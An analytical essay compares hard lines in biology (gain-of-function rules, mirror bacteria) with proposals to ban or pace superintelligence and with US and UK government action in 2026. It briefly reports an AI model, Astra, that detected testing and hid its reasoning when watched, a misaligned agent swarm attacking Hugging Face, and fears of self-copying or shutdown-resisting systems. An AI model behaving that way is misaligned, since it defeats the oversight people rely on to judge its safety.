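In gain-of-function research on pathogens, scientists alter a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do this to learn how germs may evolve and to test vaccines and drugs. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson recounts in *The Fauci factor* that the modern dispute began in late 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

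In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year. Anthony Fauci, who ran the American institute that funds much of this research, argued that a pandemic was more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, and that the experiments would help people prepare. Wain-Hobson replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. He adds that the next pandemic came from a bat coronavirus, not H5N1. That counts against claims that the work could predict pandemics, but H5N1 could still cause a pandemic.

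In 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, according to Reason (2025). The pause affected some work that few people considered reckless. The MERS virus does not normally infect mice, so researchers may have to adapt it to mice before testing a vaccine in them, which gives the virus a new host. NIH soon exempted several such projects.

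A review system replaced the pause in 2017. It covered experiments that officials expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. Officials referred only a handful of projects for review. NIH had decided that one project it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the rules, because nobody had shown that its bat coronaviruses could infect people. Researchers there combined parts of different bat viruses, and some mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than those infected with the original. Critics called this gain-of-function research, while NIH called it an unexpected result of work outside the definition. NIH's decision depended on a forecast, and a ban on training an AI with certain capabilities would too.

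The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that NIH suspended funding for the research that June. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

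The United States Government's (2026) new policy lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a change in the hosts a germ can infect. Agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of them if the research could also seriously harm society. If research with the same possible harm only "could potentially result" in one of these outcomes, an independent body must first confirm that it is not prohibited. The boundary is therefore between a substantial risk and a potential one, and the policy gives no figure for either.

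Ordinary experiments can aim at the listed outcomes, as these hypothetical cases illustrate.

| Experiment | Why a scientist might do it | Outcome on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Grow a flu virus alongside a new drug until it resists | To learn how soon the drug could fail | Resistance to treatment |
| Adapt a human virus to mice | To test a vaccine before giving it to people | A change in host |
| Rebuild an extinct virus from its genetic sequence | To learn why it killed so many people | Return of an extinct germ |

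In each case the scientist seeks the outcome, so the decision depends on how much harm it could cause. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh that harm against any contribution to medicines or vaccines. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about the mouse experiment.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories in the US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research will hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief would rather invest in safer laboratories and training. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the provision for doubtful cases because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. A shorter list would protect more vaccine research, but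 it would give a determined researcher more ways to evade it.

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either class, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal falls into neither. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. This penalty is severe for a university but matters little to a privately funded laboratory, which the policy only encourages to adopt similar oversight. The policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. It also permits purely computational work, such as designing a dangerous virus with software, unless a foreign institution or country of concern is involved.

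In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Implementation has been slow. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates for researchers, still described projects that might be prohibited as paused while NIH prepared its requirements. Some of these projects may turn out to be permissible.

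### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

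In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to mirror-image ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. A mirror version of *E. coli* could still grow, since *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left or right form. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

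The evidence is necessarily indirect. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies, but nobody has observed a mirror organism infecting anything. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that mirror bacteria would start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer nutrients. According to the news site KZ24, British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells.

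Adamala and colleagues want to forbid research that aims to create mirror bacteria, as well as the making of a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. Research on individual mirror molecules would continue, because some could become drugs that last longer in the body. Most work on building ordinary synthetic cells would also continue. A proposal to ban general AI and keep tool AI is similar, but biologists have a clearer boundary because a mirror bacterium could reproduce, unlike a mirror protein.

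The scientists who oppose creating mirror bacteria also reject an exemption for versions with built-in safeguards. A laboratory could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but mutation or human error could defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could fairly easily remove the dependence.

The warning changed what its authors did. Kate Adamala, its lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a major American grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Scientists have since discussed the risk in Manchester, Paris and, in September 2026, Singapore. KZ24 reports that, also in 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy to prevent anyone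 anywhere from creating mirror life.

The American policy of July 2026 added a government commitment. Under a footnote in the policy, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. The rule covers only American federal funding, and no treaty forbids the work.

Purchases of materials could provide another check. From July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of mirror-image building blocks. A regulator could then trace these purchases, as it could trace AI chips, before anyone had built the banned organism or AI system.

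Mirror life is the closest precedent for a hard line drawn in advance. Scientists identified a class of organism, concluded that nobody should make it, and left related research open. But their restraint has hardly been tested. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the ability to create it 10 to 30 years away, so nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without the warning. Better evidence of restraint is that researchers gave up a goal they had been working towards.

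### When scientists held back

Mint attributes the halt on mirror life to five conditions. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability. The community was small enough to coordinate, no state had staked its position on developing the capability first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Mint suggests that the halt might have failed if any one of these conditions had been missing.

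The older cases suggest that the conditions matter more for some kinds of restraint than for others. Molecular biologists disagreed about the danger in 1974, but the halt held because they lost little by waiting a few months. Nearly all of He Jiankui's colleagues opposed making gene-edited babies, but he needed only a small team and willing parents. The leading bird-flu researchers wanted to continue, so lasting restrictions had to come from the government that funded them. Three administrations in a row changed those rules.

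General AI meets few of Mint's conditions. Experts disagree about whether it would escape control, the American government treats it as a race with China, and investors have put enormous sums into the companies building it. James Smith, a co-author of the mirror-life warning, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate creating mirror life would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation at least a thousand times that. Adamala and colleagues could also argue that scientists, unlike AI companies, would lose little by stopping work towards mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

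Scher and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred critical staff, not many more than the number of people who attended Asilomar, so the number involved is less of an obstacle than it seems. But these staff work for competing firms that do not depend on public grants. A government can stop most virologists by withdrawing research funding, but to stop these firms it would need control over something else they cannot do without, such as chips.

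A single breach could also do more harm with mirror bacteria or general AI than with gene editing. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children and any descendants they may have, and China could tighten its law afterwards. If Adamala and colleagues are right, one escaped mirror bacterium could do irreversible damage around the world. Aguirre fears something similar from an AI that people cannot control. If he is right, a professional norm that even one laboratory ignores would not be enough protection.

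## Where the AI safety community stands

Unlike the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, people who work on AI safety have not agreed on what nobody should make. Some want governments to outlaw superintelligence, and others want companies to approach it more slowly. Many people who work on AI safety are employed by the companies building the most advanced models.

### Calls for a prohibition

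The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

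The institute's announcement (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also lists political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

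Neither condition for ending the ban has a threshold. If a tenth of experts could block a consensus, the ban might never end. If a bare majority were enough, it could end while thousands of experts still expected a disaster. The signatories also read the text differently. Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, thinks superintelligent machines are immoral and completely unnecessary, so he might oppose them even if scientists agreed on how to control them.

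Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute had previously asked for less. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but none of the leading laboratories announced one.

Organisations that support a ban disagree about how much current work it should stop. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which some released models already exceed, so the leading laboratories would have to give up their main work at once. ControlAI has a narrower target. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, wants to outlaw swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and no human can control. He considers other AI vital for defence, science and the economy. Aguirre would draw the line at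 AGI, well below the one in the statement his institute organised.

In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil-society groups published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it repeats the call to halt superintelligence, with the same two conditions, and adds red lines against systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. The coalition also wants safeguards against concentrated power, limits on AI that exploits children, a bar on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for some executives. These additions attract more supporters but make their support harder to interpret, since a parent worried about chatbots might sign without a view on superintelligence.

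### What the polls measured

The institute released a poll of about 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. According to Hardin's summary, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported today's unregulated development.

With a sample of that size, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the wording is a bigger concern. Hardin paraphrases the questions instead of printing them. As paraphrased, the option 64% chose sounds like ordinary caution, because few people would want a company to build something before scientists agree it is safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, nevertheless claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo, including people who wanted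 regulation without a ban and people with no opinion.

Other polls suggest widespread unease. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The News International cites a survey in which Americans preferred human control to faster development by eight to one. Someone could hold either view and still prefer slowing AI development to banning it. The published summaries also don't mention a question about whether people would want a halt if China continued, which is the choice American politicians think they face.

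### Pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown.

AI Futures, a research group, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Pacing in this sense also requires a line, because a regulator would have to prohibit anyone from building AI above a certain level before a certain date. The regulator would face the same problems of definition and measurement as under a ban.

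Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and he also wanted companies in democracies to agree to limit the rate of progress. That agreement would require the American government to waive antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

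His September essay does not accept a line that nobody may cross. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he described four levels of agreement for talks with authoritarian governments, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He was therefore willing to discuss a pause with China, but did not commit Anthropic to one.

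Dario Amodei moved closer to a hard line in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to do this, a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wanted a principled way to distinguish this from routine uses of AI in research.

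His method is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic would meanwhile try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. Its researchers would have to rely on the previous model about 12% of the time with a 14-day wait, and 75% of the time with a 90-day wait. They could keep working in either case, and nothing would limit how capable the models eventually became. The proposal restricts an activity for a fixed time and leaves every class of AI legal.

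Amodei also made a promise that is closer to a hard line. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe they couldn't, "we would stop". As worded, the promise applies whatever competitors do. However, Anthropic itself would judge whether AI could be built safely, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how it would discover that it was wrong about safety.

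Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone. Amodei's reasons suggest he would still say no, because a universal pause would address only his worry about authoritarian states.

The table compares what each group would forbid and what laboratories could still do.

| Position | What it would forbid | What laboratories could still do |
|---|---|---|
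| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that makes training cheaper | Run existing models and train much smaller ones |
| Aguirre | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability | Build tools, and agents that lack one of those properties |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold | Build anything less capable |
| ControlAI (Miotti) | Superintelligence | Build other AI for defence, science and business |
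| Pro-Human AI Declaration (The News International) | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold, and systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown | Build other AI, with tests for some risks before release |
| Amodei | Full recursive self-improvement, by means of a waiting period | Train models of any capability, subject to audits |

Even supporters of pacing disagree about what it involves. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, a company's own researchers could keep using its newest models to build the next ones, which is the process that worries Amodei most. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause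 but complains that nobody knows what it means or how to implement it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improvement to SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody outside a data centre can measure a rate of self-improvement the way a satellite can count missiles. The waiting period is easier to check because an evaluator inside the company could look up which model did which research, though a foreign government would have to trust that evaluator.

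The evaluators also need good access and someone to act on what they find. Mowshowitz says the companies have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as his model are effective because governments can impose serious penalties.

### Whether extra time makes AI safer

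Miotti thinks that pacing "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand", because a company that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence slowly has still built one. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thought the proposal in Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised the 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, the waits would delay a catastrophe by 84 days in total.

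Amodei answers that extra time would now be useful. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from present models about what can go wrong, and he believes another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

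Miotti's claim that pacing would do nothing holds only if safety research makes no progress in the extra time. If a year's delay reduced the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, pacing would save many lives in expectation, although Miotti would reasonably refuse to accept a 15% risk. He sees no technical solution in sight, and some recent evidence supports him. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers could not establish whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More months of the same tests would help little, so the value of pacing depends on whether researchers use the time to find better ones.

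### Objections to a prohibition

Critics of a ban worry about both how governments would enforce it and what people would lose. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that governments could sustain an indefinite pause only with very intrusive worldwide controls, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

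Miotti replies in Persuasion that a ban can target an industry instead of private citizens, because few firms make advanced chips and the largest data centres are easy to spot. He concedes that monitoring could become impossible within a few years as algorithms and hardware improve. He treats this as a reason to act soon, but it also supports Barnett's position, since a ban lasting decades would have to cover far more computers, or some people could evade it.

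The power to enforce a ban could be dangerous. Whoever decides which training runs may proceed, and can disable the rest, controls an important technology for everyone else. Miotti rejects a global regulator and instead proposes a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and stop others from building it, but countries outside the coalition would have little say in its decisions. Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that the present course also concentrates power, in a few companies that nobody elected.

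The objection to a hard line that involves human lives most directly is that people would die during the delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the risk widely known, argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is like having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He found that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people now alive.

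A simplified calculation illustrates his reasoning. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7%, die each year. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. An eighteen-month pause, whose effect on cancer cures ChinaTalk discusses, would have to lower it by about 1.1 points.

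A ban could meet that standard if safety research were productive. Reducing the risk from 20% to 10% over ten years, for example, would average one percentage point a year. But once research stalls, each further year of delay does harm and brings no benefit, so on this reasoning a ban should eventually end even if the problem remains unsolved. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, and counting them makes a long delay much easier to justify.

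Supporters of a ban reply that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence. Hardin's announcement promotes controllable tools for health, energy and education. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT or Claude, which might transform medicine. Such tools would reduce the harm from delay, but nobody can estimate well by how much, because that depends on which cures need a more capable system.

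Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, warned in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely, in which one or a few AIs quickly become far more capable. She also expected a pause to confine safety research to weaker models and push other research into secrecy or into countries with looser rules. Leicht thinks halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder.

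Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts three years, and each year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. Whoever first broke the ban or restarted after it could use 216 times (8 × 27) as much effective computation as before. Without a ban, developers might have reached the same level gradually and noticed problems along the way.

The MIRI draft partly addresses this. If its research restrictions worked perfectly, the factor of 27 would disappear, leaving an eightfold jump. Governments could reduce the jump further by limiting chip production. But restricting research means interviewing scientists and examining what people ask AI to do, so this reply to Belrose strengthens Barnett's objection. Miotti's narrower ban would allow most training to continue, so the potential jump would be smaller. But it would also leave developers closer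 to superintelligence, so a cheat would have less work left to do.

### Whether there is a professional norm

If AI researchers had a norm against building superintelligence, people who worked towards it would face penalties, as He Jiankui did when he lost his position after editing embryos. Few such penalties exist. No leading AI conference appears to reject papers for making general AI more capable, and no major public funder appears to withhold grants for that reason. AI companies pay people very well to make general AI more capable.

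Some people have refused to take part. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry was gambling with everyone's lives. He said that some colleagues share his fears but express them more cautiously in public, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026). If he is right, more insiders are worried than publicly dissent, and they feel pressure to keep quiet about the danger. A norm against building general AI would instead put pressure on the people building it.

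Others stay despite similar fears. Infobae mentions an Anthropic safety lead who put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Such people may reason, as Amodei does, that careful developers can lower the risk for the whole industry. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in it. Norms can spread this way, but so far the practices that have spread are ways of building AI more carefully, and he gives no example of a company giving up a type of system as a result.

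A few current employees of AI companies publicly support a ban. Several endorsed the American bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Endorsing a law is easier for an employee than resigning, because the employee can keep working until the law passes, and the law would then bind competitors too.

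The Future of Life Institute's statement has 71,390 signatures, about 14 times the number of technical staff at the top AI companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 5,000. But most signatories could not build a superintelligence, so they give up little by opposing one. A better measure is how many of the 5,000 refuse to work on it. If 100 of them had endorsed the American bill, that would be only 2%. The employees in the press reports had not left their jobs.

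Safety researchers disagree about whether insiders should stop. In late 2026 they were debating a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), under which OpenAI, Anthropic and their employees would stop without waiting for anyone else. The writer Scott Alexander opposed it. Häggström, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supported it. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to take every chance to delay doing so.

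## What governments have done so far

As of early December 2026, no major government had outlawed work on superintelligence, so employees who endorsed the proposed American ban could still legally do it. Bills in Washington and London would ban it, but neither had passed. Several national leaders had called for humans to stay in control of AI. The laws in force mostly set conditions on how companies release and use AI.

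### The bill in Congress

Sanders and Casar want to punish anyone who tries to violate or get around their ban on superintelligence or their pause on advanced AI. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. Prison terms could deter executives from taking risks so large that the threat of having to pay damages would not deter them.

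A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban. The pause would last until the department was running and had written its rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit specialists whom the companies pay very well, and federal agencies often take more than a year to complete a major rule. The pause could therefore easily outlast the American lead over China, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months.

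The sponsors try to deal with this in the bill's foreign-policy clause, which would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, work with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department and the State Department would pursue the agreements together, according to Roll Call. However, the pause at home would begin even without them. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

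The bill's political prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Both versions were still in committee at that point (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). From January, Democrats will chair the committees and can hold hearings on it. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law. This one would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, the sponsors would need two thirds of each chamber (67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody voted), including many Republicans.

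Democrats and safety groups do not all want the same thing either. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and wrote that "it can't wait until 2027". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the bill's launch by asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but would not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach" but also wants Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal.

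Voters have restricted AI companies locally, mainly because of worries about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure rather than general AI. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the midterms, with about 33 restrictive ones passing. A company that loses one of these votes can build its data centre elsewhere and train the same model there.

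### Trump's position and his new word for AI

The bill's sponsors would need either Trump's signature or the votes to override his veto, and he has repeatedly rejected international controls. At the United Nations on 22 September, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He accepts that AI has risks but wants Americans to handle them without outside rules. In the Shenzhen speech, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully.

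Trump has also changed his administration's term for AI. He told the UN that he would call it "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". His officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including software already on the market. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, has adopted the term too, and its article *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains SI as the technology "commonly known as artificial intelligence".

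The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who uses the word "superintelligence" in its older sense. On 22 November, Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Ansari shared his essay when she called for a ban. A VOA reader could easily conclude that she wanted to ban all AI.

Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" does not change what the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid, because a court would apply the definition in the statute. His usage could still make the bill harder to pass, since voters who have learned the new meaning may think a ban on superintelligence would outlaw ChatGPT. It also means that when the administration reports an agreement on superintelligence, the agreement may cover nothing more advanced than a chatbot or a targeting program.

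### The White House accord and binding American rules

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

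The accord could still be useful. An outside auditor may find that a company has ignored its own safety rules, and a board that has received the warning cannot easily claim ignorance in a later lawsuit. But an auditor of internal controls checks whether a company does what it has promised, so a company that openly plans to build superintelligence could pass the audit if it follows its own procedures. Before the accord, Casar argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

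Some US states have passed binding laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws could give regulators information they would need under a ban, but a company that complies can keep building more capable models.

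The federal government has been much stricter about China's access to computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to China, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said they had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

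US export controls on chips are evidence that Washington can restrict access to compute. They may also make a later agreement harder to verify, because they encourage China to build a separate chip supply chain that inspectors would have to cover.

### The bill in Westminster

On 8 September, Alex Sobel introduced Britain's bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, as well as Robin Butler, who once headed the civil service. The signatories come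 from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

The signatories make up only about 5% of the members of the two Houses. The government, which controls most of the Commons timetable, replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule rarely become law without government support.

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it. They often run out of time on the Fridays set aside for backbench bills, and a single MP who objects can then stop a bill from going further that day. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described a debate led by Lake, a Welsh MP from Plaid Cymru, as the first on the subject, which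 suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill five days earlier.

Lake's aims are close to Sobel's. Mansfield (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake wants the government to restrict the development of superintelligence and pursue an international agreement to control it. The debate was planned for the evening of 26 October. Evening debates of this kind let a minister respond to an MP's concerns, but they usually end without a vote and cannot change the law.

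### Burnham's four guardrails

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times judgment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). Two events seem to have changed that. One was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not established who was responsible. The other was the letter of 29 November from the directors of the AI Security Institute.

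The institute was "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). It warned that on the current path AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. This is a strong warning from a government's own testers, who also doubted current safety techniques. It supports tighter control of frontier AI but leaves open whether that means a ban, a slower pace or better tests.

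On 30 November Burnham responded by calling for a line in the sand and four guardrails. The table shows how they would apply to a hypothetical company that has built the kind of system Aguirre would forbid, one that outperforms top experts in every field and works unsupervised for months.

| Guardrail | What the company could offer | Would it stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | A monitoring team and a way to shut the system down | Only if a regulator demands proof that both would work on this system |
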